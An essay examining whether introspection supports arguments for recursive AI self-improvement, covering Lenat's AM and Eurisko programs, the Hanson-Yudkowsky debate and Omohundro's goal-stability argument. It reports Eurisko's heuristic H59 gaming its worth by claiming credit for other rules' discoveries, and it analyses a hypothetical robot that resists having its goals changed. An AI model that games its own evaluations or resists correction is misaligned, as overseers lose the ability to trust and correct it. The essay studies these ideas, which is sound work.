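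The French student can therefore report some of her progress reliably. She decided to start testing herself on Tuesday, so she can report that she did. If she also keeps her scores, she can report that she has improved and by how much. Without scores, she should trust her sense of the amount least, because students and developers who relied on that sense were wrong even about whether an effect was positive or negative. Her belief that self-testing caused the improvement could be correct, but she would be inferring it, much as her friend would.

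People's confidence is also some guide to whether their solutions are right. In *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe (2016) asked 51 people to work out how magic tricks were done and to say whether each solution had come by insight. Solutions attributed to insight were more often correct, and people were more confident in them. But confidence was a better guide to correctness for solutions that had not come by insight. People were also more likely to choose the same wrong answer again later if it had come by insight.

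## AM and Eurisko: programs built from one researcher's introspection

Someone who turns their own habits of thought into a program can run it, change it and run it again, whereas the French student can't repeat her year without self-testing to see whether the self-testing caused her progress. Douglas Lenat began writing such programs at Stanford in the mid-1970s. His program AM looked for new mathematical concepts, and its successor, Eurisko, also looked for better rules for finding them. Together they are the most direct historical test of whether introspection can show how to build a mind that improves itself.

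### Where the rules came from

Lenat said the main source of AM's rules was "personal introspection". In *Automating the Discovery of Scientific Concepts*, a seminar at the RAND Corporation, Lenat (1976) explained that he had chosen mathematics partly because he had some research experience in it. He could therefore "extract the needed heuristics by introspection" and did not have to question other people. The General Problem Solver, by contrast, had drawn on recordings of other people at work.

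Lenat knew that introspection would miss many of an expert's rules because, he said, they come to mind only in situations where the expert might use them. He suggested a questionnaire that would take experts through every kind of situation in turn. He also described imagining that the program had made a discovery and asking which rules it would have needed, but he thought that asking experts to introspect was "somewhat fairer". In his doctoral thesis, *AM* (Lenat, 1976), he mentions analysing a great many past discoveries and writing down a new rule whenever one was needed.

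These methods are hard to separate. A mathematician who asks himself how he would have found prime numbers already knows what prime numbers are, and may invent a rule that leads to them.

### How AM reached prime numbers

AM started with 115 simple concepts, such as sets, equality and deletion, and about 250 heuristics. It was given nothing about numbers or proof. Each concept had about 25 slots for information such as its definition, examples, generalisations and estimated worth, and most were initially empty. AM only ever chose a slot and tried to fill it. The heuristics guided both steps and sometimes led it to add a new concept with empty slots of its own.

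AM kept an agenda of possible tasks, each with a list of reasons and a rating from 0 to 1,000. If a second heuristic proposed a task already on the agenda, AM added the new reason and raised the rating to the square root of the sum of the squares of the old rating and the new reason's value. For example, a task rated 300 that gained a reason worth 400 would rise to 500. AM worked on the highest-rated task and dropped tasks whose ratings were too low.

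When at least ten times as many things failed a test as passed it, one of AM's heuristics suggested trying a weaker test. AM found very few examples of equal sets, so it weakened equality and arrived at "has the same length as". A heuristic called CANONIZE then looked for a way to turn any two lists of the same length into identical lists. Haase (1986), an MIT researcher who rebuilt part of AM, explains in the report *Discovery Systems* that the solution was to replace every item with the symbol T. A list of three fruits and a list of three cities both become T T T, which can serve as the number three.

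From there, Lenat traced the route to primes like this:

| Starting point | Heuristic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, and pairing every item in one set with every item in another | Look for the missing operation that connects them | Multiplication (sets of 7 and 8 items give 56 pairs) |
| Multiplication | Look at the inverse of an interesting operation | The divisors of a number |
| Divisors | Look at whatever produces an extreme result | Numbers with very few divisors, the primes |

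A mathematician might well notice herself using the last heuristic. It applies beyond primes, and AM also used it at the other extreme, on numbers with unusually many divisors. Lenat reports that this led to several interesting questions.

AM went on to conjecture that every number has a unique factorisation into primes. By restricting addition to primes, it also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It proved nothing, and on its own it found no mathematics new to the world. But when Lenat added a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry, AM was almost as productive there. By the standard Grosse proposed, the introspected rules were a good source of ideas.

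Lenat had to make his heuristics more precise to turn them into a program. He summed up the difficulty as "Just because you can talk about something doesn't mean you understand it". In English, he could say that performing one operation after another is interesting if the result is the same kind of thing as the starting point. AM needed a formula to calculate how interesting the combination was from the worth of each part.

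Lenat called some of AM's assumptions "convenient falsehoods". In the RAND talk, he said it was "quite dangerous" to assume that one number could measure how worthwhile any task was. He also dropped a component called Intuitions, although mathematicians often credit their discoveries to intuition. The program was left with the parts of his thinking that he could state as rules, plus a good deal of arithmetic that he had presumably never observed in his own thinking.

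### Rules that change other rules

AM eventually stopped finding much of interest. Lenat first thought this was because it had moved into new fields, such as number theory, with heuristics meant for sets. A mathematician in that position would learn new heuristics, so the obvious remedy was to have the program study heuristics too, and in 1976 he began work on Eurisko.

Eurisko represented heuristics the same way as mathematical concepts, as objects with slots, so any heuristic could examine, copy or alter another. *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 account of the program, gives an example. A rule called H12 had succeeded many times, and another heuristic was to generalise anything that had often succeeded. H12's quick test for possible relevance required several conditions joined by AND, and Eurisko changed AND to OR. The new version passed the quick test much more often but was truly relevant no more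 often than before. Eurisko deleted it, then wrote several rules that would each have prevented the mistake, and tried them out. One rule that survived was never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions.

This is a small case of recursive self-improvement, because the surviving rule improved how Eurisko made rules. But such successes came only after years of failure. At first, Eurisko's changes to good heuristics almost always produced useless heuristics, "often worse than useless".

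Some later failures came from Eurisko's freedom to change anything. One of the first heuristics it created, H59, soon had nearly the highest possible worth. Lenat examined it and found that whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko could also have altered any safeguard he wrote, so he put a small amount of code where it could not make changes. Under another rule, all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be removed. Eurisko happened to apply that rule to itself early on, and so removed it.

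Lenat had also represented the program's control code, which chose topics, tasks and rules, in a form that Eurisko could rewrite. Its changes to this code "always resulted in bugs", which Lenat put down to the program's poor grasp of programming and of learning. The explicit control code was still useful for explaining what Eurisko was doing and for catching infinite loops. Eurisko occasionally improved other parts of its code, for example by replacing an equality test with a faster one. Most such replacements introduced errors, because Lenat had usually chosen the right test already.

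### The naval fleets

Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game, Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron. Players spent an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of futuristic ships, choosing about 50 features for each ship, and then fought one another. The rules ran to more than a hundred pages. Lenat gave Eurisko a conventional fleet of twenty large ships and let it alter the design, simulate battles between versions, and turn the differences between winners and losers into design rules.

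Eurisko's fleet for the 1981 national tournament had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons. Nearly everyone else brought about twenty large, more agile ships with one enormous gun each. In a typical first exchange of fire, Eurisko lost 15 ships and the opponent lost 5, which left 81 against 15. After three more exchanges, 46 ships remained against 1. Eurisko won the tournament, although nobody connected with it had played the game before. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

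Many of Eurisko's ideas exploited quirks in the game's rules. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first such hit still left enough people to run the ship. It also discovered the value of a tiny, agile ship when the only survivor of an awful fleet was a lifeboat that nobody could hit.

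Lenat thought that Eurisko benefited from having no common sense about warships. Most human designers had carried over ideas that work in real life, so they left many possible fleets unexplored. This is a reason not to use introspection to predict what such a program will find. A player who asked herself how she would design a good fleet would probably have pictured a fleet like the twenty large ships.

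But Lenat helped Eurisko win. Each morning, after the program had run overnight, he deleted rules he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and wrote that neither could have won without the other. In mathematics, which people had already explored thoroughly, Eurisko ran for about 500 hours and produced some 200 interesting concepts and 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

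### Why small changes worked in mathematics

After Eurisko's early failures, Lenat reconsidered why AM had succeeded. If good heuristics explained AM's success, applying them to other heuristics should have worked too.

Lenat explained that AM had been searching among short programs. Each concept was defined by code that checked whether something was an example of it, written in LISP, a programming language with roots in mathematics. The definition of a set of sets, for instance, is roughly "this is a set, and everything in it is a set". Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gives the definition of a list of lists, another sensible concept, and AM could do this without understanding sets. Because LISP can state many useful mathematical ideas in a line or two, small changes to the code for one idea often produced another.

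The advantage faded as AM progressed. Its later definitions built on earlier ones and grew to half a page, and a small change to code that long rarely yields anything worthwhile. Heuristics had this problem from the start. Each had an IF part and a THEN part, and in many of them one part was more than a page long. LISP had no special connection with heuristics, so changing a line usually broke the heuristic.

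To remedy this, Lenat split the two parts into dozens of specialised slots. As the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, the old methods of changing and combining code began to produce good heuristics. Eurisko needed roughly one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found.

This diagnosis gives the introspected rules much less credit for AM's success. If a large share of the changes available to AM led somewhere interesting, its success is weak evidence that its heuristics were good at choosing among them. Lenat wrote that, seen this way, AM's success looked "much more like a fluke". Introspection had given him some of the rules that guide a mathematician, but it could not have shown him the fit between LISP and mathematics, because that was a fact about a programming language.

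The diagnosis also comes from one person looking back at his own work. Lenat acknowledged that he was explaining AM and Eurisko with principles he had drawn from AM and Eurisko, which is circular, and that only new tasks could test those principles. His first explanation had also seemed convincing. In his thesis experiments, AM kept working when he moved many of its settings away from their tuned values, while a few of its starting concepts, such as equality, had a very large effect. These results fit the later diagnosis, but they don't show how AM would have done without heuristics.

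### Critics and a partial reconstruction

Other researchers could not easily check either explanation, because they could not tell exactly what AM did. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used the program as a case study of a wider fault in AI research, that of building impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". Lenat conceded many of the details. For instance, his thesis listed 243 separate rules, but he had coded some of them together, so the program had about 150, some very large.

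If the rules in the thesis are tidied versions of the rules in the program, AM's success is evidence for the program's rules rather than for the tidied ones. This matters for judging introspection because the tidied rules are the ones that resemble what a mathematician notices in her own thinking, and they may have left out some of what made the program work.

Lenat and Brown (1983), in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, had by then set out the diagnosis about LISP, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed a longer version directly after Ritchie and Hanna's critique. In the longer version, Lenat and Brown did not settle which rules had done what, but they raised a question close to Ritchie and Hanna's when they asked "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts that such programs discover. AM's lists of Ts show why they asked, since AM had found a way to make lists identical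 and Lenat named the result "Numbers". A reader who sees that name will credit the program with more than it had done, as McDermott's programmer does with her loop called UNDERSTAND.

Haase made a stronger check by trying to build such a program himself. A prototype of his program, Cyrano, closely followed the published descriptions of AM and reproduced about half of AM's reported performance. AM's methods were therefore not entirely obscure, and they didn't depend on Lenat being at the keyboard. But this result doesn't show whether the other half failed because the code differed, the descriptions left out details, or Lenat wasn't there to help.

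Haase thought Lenat's diagnosis was correct but incomplete. Multiplication was only one small change away from AM's starting concepts, and divisors were five changes away, so a program that tried everything would eventually have found both. Haase admired AM for turning its findings into new concepts and building on them. Once it had defined numbers, it could look for patterns among them.

He also explained AM's stall differently. In a second paper, *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) argued that a discovery program can keep going only if it can feed its new concepts back into the process that made them. CANONIZE could not do this, because it recognised only a few simple changes to lists, such as reordering or deleting items, and the numbers it produced had no structure of that kind for it to work on. AM used it only once, for its most important step. Lenat had first tried to fix AM's problems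 by having a program find new heuristics, and later by shortening the code. Haase instead redesigned CANONIZE for Cyrano, aiming to make it work on its own results.

Lenat and Haase described AM's discovery of primes differently. Lenat credited the rule about extremes. Haase wrote that AM found that some factorisations consist of just two numbers, then looked for the numbers that have them. Both descriptions could fit parts of the same run. But if two experts can credit different rules in a program whose rules are written down, a mathematician's account of which habit led to her own discovery deserves at least as much doubt.

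### Computing power and human help

A decade after AM, nobody had run the experiments that would decide between these explanations, as Dietterich (1987) complained in *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an AI mailing list. By then Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum had published a third explanation, that the programs were ultimately limited by their lack of the vast stock of everyday knowledge that people share.

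Dietterich suspected that all three were wrong. He proposed that AM's ways of combining concepts generated so many interesting new ones that neither the heuristics nor LISP mattered much. He thought AM had rarely altered the code of its definitions, which contradicts Lenat's account. As evidence, he cited a program by Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, that applied a set of operations to everything it had. It rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and more without changing the internal code of its starting concepts.

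Shen's result suggests that brute force can easily reach much of elementary arithmetic. It provides less evidence about how a program would recognise which of its products deserve attention, the heuristics' other main function. Shen may also have chosen operations he knew would lead to arithmetic, just as Lenat may have chosen heuristics he knew would lead to primes.

Slow computers may have been part of the trouble. Eurisko spent 1,300 hours on the fleets and ten times as long on the design of computer chips, where about one in 500 of the plausible devices it examined was interesting. Lenat remarked that at one in a billion, the task would have been out of reach in the 1980s. A much faster machine could cope with those odds, but it would help less with long pieces of code. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra line halves the chance that a random change produces something useful. A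 computer a million times faster would then make up for only about twenty extra lines, and Lenat had cut the average length by 57 lines. Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that they had expected computing time to be the ultimate limit, but that it was not. Current agents that rewrite their own code have far more computing time, and they have language models to suggest the changes.

Human help is harder to rule out. Besides naming AM's numbers and sorting Eurisko's rules each morning, Lenat tidied up Eurisko's work in number theory by hand, for example by replacing a slow method of factoring with a fast one. Eurisko's fleets are better evidence on this point than AM's primes, because nobody knew the winning design in advance and could have deliberately steered the program towards it. But Lenat did part of the work of improvement by deleting bad rules every twelve hours, and his estimate that he did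 60% of it is his own impression.

Researchers may now be able to learn more about both programs. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, by White_Flame, describes finding them in a Stanford archive in November 2023, after Lenat's files became accessible following his death. Another programmer, seveno4, has published a version of Eurisko that runs on a modern computer, in *EURISKO*. If a researcher also got AM running, she could remove its heuristics a few at a time, or replace them with random choices, and count how many concepts AM still reached. She could also check how often AM altered its own definitions, which would settle the disagreement between Lenat and Dietterich.

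The case so far supports a limited conclusion. One mathematically trained programmer, Douglas Lenat, used introspection to find rules that helped produce a working program, which is more than most introspection has achieved. He then misjudged why the program worked, so he spent years trying to improve it in a way that could not succeed. His rules may still have described his own thinking accurately, but neither program tests whether they did.

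Lenat did not consider changing the slots until 1979, three years into the work on Eurisko. He found the new ones by reading the code of his heuristics and looking for repetition. Many rules, for example, ended by printing a message, a pattern anyone with the same listing could have noticed, so he gave printing a slot of its own.

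## Which premises of the recursive self-improvement argument depend on introspection

Eurisko could read and change the same code that Lenat read in 1979, but it was Lenat who noticed what needed changing. People who expect machines to improve themselves rapidly think a more capable program would notice this itself. They have given several arguments for this, only some of which rely on claims about human introspection.

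### Four versions of the argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic version of the argument in 1965. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) quotes the main passage. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, and called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

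The philosopher David Chalmers turned the argument into a proof by induction in 2010. As Yampolskiy summarises it, the proof starts with a machine, AI₀, that can build a slightly more capable one, AI₁. If each new machine can do the same, some later machine will be superintelligent. Chalmers says the proof depends on a *proportionality thesis*, the claim that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design the next machine.

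Neither version requires a machine to introspect. It could design its successor without knowing how its own thinking works, just as an engineer can design a bridge without knowing how their own thinking works.

Part III of Yudkowsky's 2002 paper brings in self-knowledge by describing a *seed AI*, a system designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. A seed AI would have better access to its own workings than people have to theirs, and it would become partly responsible for its own abilities. If it improved its memory, for example, it might then be clever enough to improve its memory again.

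Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* instead argues from history that whatever improves other things has, until now, hardly changed while doing so. For example, cats did not redesign the natural selection that produced them, and science has not redesigned the human brains that produced it. A machine that could rewrite all of itself would have no such fixed part.

Yudkowsky debated this argument with the economist Robin Hanson on a blog later that year, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. There Yudkowsky compares past progress to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow at a constant speed. If the wheelbarrow went faster the further it had gone, its progress would become exponential.

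Together, these versions rest on six premises:

| Premise | Main support | Without introspective evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Designing minds is an intellectual task | Definition | Stands |
| 2. Humans have not rewritten the brain that does their thinking | History and neuroscience | Stands |
| 3. Humans cannot inspect concept formation, attention or skill learning from within | Experiments and neuroscience, as well as introspection | Mostly stands, but is too sweeping about attention |
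| 4. A machine could have better access to its own workings | Engineering | Stands for reading and copying code, but not yet for understanding it |
| 5. Better access yields better redesign | Analogy with human engineers | Weak, and introspection adds little |
| 6. Gains compound | Analogies with evolution and economic growth | Open, and introspection could not settle it |

Good and Chalmers need only the first and last of these, besides a machine to start the process. Yudkowsky uses the other four to explain why a machine might improve itself in ways that people can't.

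### What history and definition support

Designing minds is an intellectual task in the ordinary sense, but a clever machine isn't necessarily good at it. Good's machine can do it well only because he defined the machine as better than people at every intellectual task. A real machine might be far better than people at chess but hopeless at designing programs.

Yudkowsky has a better argument. If people build a machine with roughly human intelligence, they will have solved the programming problems involved, and it would be strange if a machine as capable as they are could never learn to solve them too. It could study its own code as a new employee studies the company's software. This would be enough for self-improvement to begin, and it requires no special introspective access.

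The premise that humans have not rewritten their own brains also doesn't depend on introspection. People today have the same major brain structures as the first farmers had. Learning changes the connections in a brain, but the machinery that learns has stayed much the same. The 2002 paper therefore calls the growth of human knowledge *weak* self-improvement, in which a roughly constant mind works on a growing stock of ideas. In *strong* self-improvement, the mind itself also improves.

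Writing and science blur this distinction, because they change how people think. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that they have shaped history but argues that they change the brain very little. For example, the first person to work out Bayes's theorem did not start thinking in accordance with it, because he had neither the knowledge nor the power to rewrite himself. Even someone who could perceive each of their own neurons could not rewire them. Poor introspection is therefore only part of the reason people haven't redesigned their brains.

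### The premise that gains from unreliable introspection

Yudkowsky lists several processes that people cannot observe in themselves, including how the core of a concept forms, how the mind allocates attention, why one thought follows another, and how practice strengthens a skill. He says that people can't form beliefs by watching these processes or deliberately change them.

Introspection alone is poor evidence for this, because someone who looks inward and finds nothing may have missed what was there. In Yudkowsky's example, people can remember a birthday party but can't remember the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, storing it. They learn from introspection only that they didn't notice this happening, and they know the hippocampus was involved because neuroscientists have studied it.

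The experiments described earlier are better evidence for this premise. Maier's solvers, the German schoolchildren and the managers of the simulated sugar factory often failed to report how they had succeeded. These failures weaken most arguments that start from introspection, but they strengthen this premise because it is about the failure of introspection.

The premise is still too strong about attention, since even Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to. A safer premise would be that people often know what they are attending to but know much less about how their minds selected it.

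People who misreport their reasons may still have some access to them, since a false explanation can preserve part of the real reason. Confabulation is therefore better evidence that people overestimate their introspective access than that they have none.

Anyone who uses this premise should be careful about relying on introspection elsewhere in the same argument. The 2002 paper uses the premise but also relies on introspection, because its AI design centres on deliberation, which people know through inner speech.

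Nor does the premise show that a machine would see any more of its own workings than people see of theirs.

### From access to redesign

The case for better machine access comes from ordinary computing. A computer can record every step a program takes, save an exact copy of its state, and run the copy with one thing changed. Nobody can do this with a brain. Yudkowsky also suggests giving an AI a sense for code, as people have vision for shapes. He compares human programmers to a blind painter who fills in a picture one pixel at a time. Such a sense would be useful, but the comparison doesn't show that anyone can build it.

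An AI could also gain access to its own thinking by keeping records, and use what it learns to think better. The 2002 paper describes a hypothetical AI called Aisa that notices when it uses a particular heuristic and what happens afterwards, and so learns to predict when the heuristic will help. It then finds that giving more computing power to one process produces useful ideas, and starts doing so whenever it needs ideas of that kind.

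However, Aisa's programmers could have learned the same thing from the same records, so this is not privileged access as defined earlier. The French student does something similar when she compares her test scores and keeps the better study method. Aisa's advantage would be that it could track thousands of processes, including ones a person would never notice.

A modern system might learn much less from reading its own code. Most of what a language model has learned is in its parameters, and a program that can print billions of them may be unable to determine what they do. Experiments are needed to find out whether such a model has more useful information about its own workings.

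The premise that better access yields better redesign is the weakest of the six. To repair an engine, a mechanic has to open the bonnet and also understand how engines work. Eurisko had excellent access to its own control code, but this did not enable it to pick out good changes.

Yudkowsky accepts much of this. He expects an early AI to improve only small parts of itself, with programmers supplying simple measures of success. He also describes four stages of understanding:

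1. The AI can rewrite code without changing the method it uses, as an *optimising compiler* does when it makes a program run faster.
2. It can recognise that two different pieces of code serve the same purpose.
3. It can connect a particular method to how useful the results are for its thinking, so it can invent and test new methods.
4. It can trace how its code produces its intelligence, and add a new process that contributes to it.

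He warns that even at the third and fourth stages, the AI's inventions may be no better than what it already has. The premise is therefore much more plausible if limited to a system that already understands what it is looking at. But a machine that understood AI design that well could also improve a different machine, as in the arguments of Good and Chalmers. Access to itself would save it time, perhaps a lot, but would not be essential.

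Part of the premise's appeal may come from imagining that we had such access ourselves. The 2002 paper says that if people could modify their own source code, they would enjoy the treadmill and turn down their boredom at tax time. This thought experiment shows why people would want access to their own code, but not how well they would use it. Most readers will know which products of the mind, such as boredom, they would like to change. The hard part is knowing what else the change would affect. Someone who turned down her boredom might finish her tax return and then spend three years on a hopeless project that boredom would have made her abandon.

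### Whether gains compound

Suppose each machine in Chalmers's series is 10% more capable than the one before. After 49 generations, the latest will be more than 100 times as capable as the first. If improvements instead get harder to find, so that the gain starts at 10% and halves each time, every machine still builds a better one, but none is ever more than about 21% more capable than the first. The proportionality thesis is meant to rule out this case, so the argument depends heavily on whether that thesis is true.

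Simple programs behave more like the second case. Yampolskiy describes a program that speeds up other programs and then itself. It might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the next, and after a few more rounds it would find no further improvements.

Yudkowsky's essay *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* compares self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Each split causes an average of *k* further splits. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes.

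For self-improvement, *k* would be the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. A small difference in *k* can greatly change the total number of improvements. If *k* is 0.5, one improvement leads to a total of two, counting itself. The total is ten at 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99, and it has no limit at 1 or above.

Yudkowsky points out that the comparison has limits. Splitting one atom is much like splitting another, but a program has to find a new improvement each time, because it can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. Some improvements also matter far more than others. Fermi could also calculate in advance when his reactor would become self-sustaining. One reader of *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* objected that Yudkowsky had no model for quantifying his prediction. Yudkowsky had written in 2002 that nobody knew where open-ended self-improvement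 would begin or how fast it would then go.

Yudkowsky's main evidence that returns need not shrink is that natural selection did not need exponentially more time for each step towards human intelligence. In the debate, he adds that a human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, not a thousand times. Hanson replied that this was far from enough to show that natural selection had avoided diminishing returns. Even if it had, a machine that redesigns itself would search for improvements in a very different way. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* concedes that its comparison with history is "mere analogic reasoning".

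No one could settle this by introspection. The French student might remember that one good study habit led her to another, but she can't feel whether her *k* is 0.9 or 1.1. To estimate it, she would have to count her improvements and work out which ones had made others possible.

### Hanson's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

Hanson's summary of Yudkowsky's argument includes the premise about human self-knowledge. In that summary, people mostly change themselves by thinking new thoughts, because they understand themselves too poorly to do more, whereas a machine could rewrite all its code. Hanson did not dispute this difference, but he doubted it would matter as much as Yudkowsky thought, because the ability to change everything about oneself does not bring "anything like the wisdom to usefully make such changes".

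He wanted forecasts to use concepts that researchers had already tested on other cases. Economists have spent decades studying how innovation affects growth, so he preferred their concepts to ones Yudkowsky had made up for the purpose. An untested concept is especially risky in a forecast about the distant future, where there is little evidence to correct it.

One of Hanson's test cases was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate a mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. The team had an excellent chance of runaway growth if tools that improve tools were enough to produce it, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders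 and users. He expected AI to improve in much the same way, with many contributors sharing the gains.

Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed the point because a better mouse does not give its inventor a better brain for designing the next one. He also questioned Hanson's choice of cases, because treating the arrival of humans, farming, industry and self-improving AI as four events of one kind assumes much of the conclusion. He compared two ways of predicting that hemlock will kill Socrates. One is to note that it has killed other people. The other is to work out what it does to nerves and muscles, which could give the right answer even for a poison nobody had taken.

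Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against the past. He reasoned that if changes to the process of improvement matter most, they should coincide with the largest jumps in growth. But writing did not seem to have caused farming, and scientific thinking had appeared several times without starting an industrial revolution. Yudkowsky answered that he was interested in how fast new designs appear, which growth measures poorly. For example, wolves might evolve to hunt better but need more food, and their numbers would then fall. Hanson asked why anyone should expect such changes to cause the next speedup if they had not caused past ones, which is a good question that the wolf example does not answer.

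Yudkowsky's stronger reply to Hanson's demand for tested concepts was that the same history can fit several theories. Computer chips improved at a steady rate for decades. This might be because time passed, because companies spent more and more on research, or because human engineers kept thinking at their usual speed. The three explanations fit the past equally well, but they predict different things if the engineers start running on the latest chips and think faster every year. Hanson's model of growth with machine workers combined the number of workers and their speed into a single quantity for labour. Yudkowsky objected that a hundred times as many researchers would not achieve what the original researchers could in a hundred times as long.

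He also doubted that many AIs would share their gains. AI programs in 2008 had such different designs that one could rarely use what another had learned, so he expected an AI's improvements to stay mostly with that AI. This was a fair description of the field then, but it fits less well now that many language models share the same basic design and developers often train one on another's output.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about Eurisko. Yudkowsky thought it had stalled for lack of insight. Hanson preferred Lenat's later view that AI programs learn slowly mainly because they know little. If Lenat was right, a machine would gain less from redesigning itself than from learning more about the world, and it could learn much of that from others.

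Each of them identified a real weakness in the other's method. Hanson was right that a theory should work on familiar cases before anyone applies it to unfamiliar ones. But humans did the research in all his familiar cases from economics, so those cases can't show what happens when the researchers themselves improve. Only data from AI systems that contribute to AI research could show that directly.

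### How discovery feels

Most of the debate relied on history rather than introspection, but the disagreement over insight came closer to relying on introspection. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky defines an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, with calculus as his main example. His definition doesn't refer to experience, and it is broad enough for him to compare insights to the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. Ribosomes made it far easier for evolution to produce many new proteins.

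Then he says that the most powerful human insights are different, because using one "doesn't feel like you're exploring" a set of possibilities, and the answer just appears. This introspective report is weak evidence that no search took place, because a search that people can't observe would feel the same as no search.

The definition does not depend on that remark. Yudkowsky's forecast is harder to separate from intuition. He expected an AI's progress to jump once it could do AI theory as human researchers do, and thought this would happen at about the time its design approached the human level. He said this timing seemed right to him "untrustworthily, but I don't know what else to trust". That is an intuition about machines rather than introspection, and he admitted how little supported it.

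Hanson thought that insights probably follow something like a power law, with many that help on a few problems and a few that help on many. This view does not rely on how discovery feels. He gave no data for it in the exchange, but historians or economists could check it by studying past inventions.

Even if he was right, most of the benefit could still come from a few large insights. Suppose 99 insights each save a laboratory one day of work and one more saves it a year. That one insight accounts for almost 80% of the time saved.

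Hanson also suggested that anyone with a theory of how Newton or Einstein made their discoveries should test it on ordinary insights first. The schoolchildren's arithmetic shortcut is a suitable test case. It made a range of problems less work to solve, so it counts as an insight by Yudkowsky's definition. If the children's reports were honest, most of them had the insight before they knew they had it.

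## Whether arguments for stable goals depend on human self-report

Many theorists expect that a machine that rewrites itself would leave its goals unchanged, even though it could change them. Their reasoning is the same as in the earlier example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill because he judges the results by what he wants now. *Preference stability*, a LessWrong entry, applies this reasoning to an imaginary machine that always does whatever it expects to produce the most paperclips. If it stopped wanting paperclips, it would make fewer of them, so by default it won't make that change.

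Most readers know little about how Gandhi made decisions, so they probably imagine being offered the pill themselves, notice that they would recoil, and assume that he would too. Yudkowsky wrote an early version of the example in the first person, saying that he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently preferred that other people not die.

The prediction in that sentence is surely right for most people, but the reason given for it is harder to confirm. A reader might recoil because she dislikes the thought of murder, fears anything that tampers with her mind, or wants to think well of herself. She could test this by imagining a pill that would make her slightly more generous, as she already wants to be. If she hesitates to take that pill too, protecting her goals can't be the whole explanation. People also do things that they know may change their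 values, such as going to university or having children.

### The argument without Gandhi

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro reached the same conclusion without asking anyone to imagine taking a pill. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that almost all self-improving systems would protect their goals from modification. The argument uses a *utility function*, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. Suppose an agent with utility function U considers replacing it with another, V. The agent uses U to compare a future in which it pursues U with one in which it pursues V. It will usually achieve less of what U rewards if it pursues V, so it will usually keep U.

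*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot that values only winning games of chess. Someone tries to make it value checkers as well. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot would win 1,000 games of chess next year if left alone, but with the new goal would divide its time and win 600 games of chess and 900 of checkers. If the new utility function, V, counts both kinds of win equally, the change scores 1,500 under V but only 600 under the current function, U, which counts only chess. The robot is still using U when it decides, so it compares 600 with 1,000 and resists the change.

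The qualifier "usually" is needed because the same calculation can favour a change. If the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that its owner will scrap it at once for resisting, then resisting is worth only 300 expected wins at chess. Accepting the new goal is worth 600, so the robot should accept it. Omohundro gives similar cases, such as a system so poor that it lets a marketer pay to alter its goals. The LessWrong user erratio suggested that even Gandhi might take the pill if he were the only person able to kill a researcher who was about to complete a dangerous AI. In all these cases the agent gives up some or all of its goals because it expects that doing so will better serve the goals it has now.

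In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, Omohundro (2009) adds some odder exceptions. For instance, an agent might give itself a taste for revenge and let others know about it to deter them from attacking.

### What the derivation assumes

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into theorems and found that it fails for some kinds of agent. They distinguished three kinds by how each evaluates the future. Here is how each would handle the offer of checkers, without the threat of scrapping:

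| Agent | How it evaluates the change | Score for keeping U | Score for switching to V | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Expects to play checkers afterwards, but counts only chess | 1,000 | 600 | Refuses |
| Ignorant | Counts only chess, and expects to go on playing only chess | 1,000 | 1,000 | Indifferent |
| Hedonistic | Scores each future by the goal it will have at the time | 1,000 | 1,500 | Accepts |

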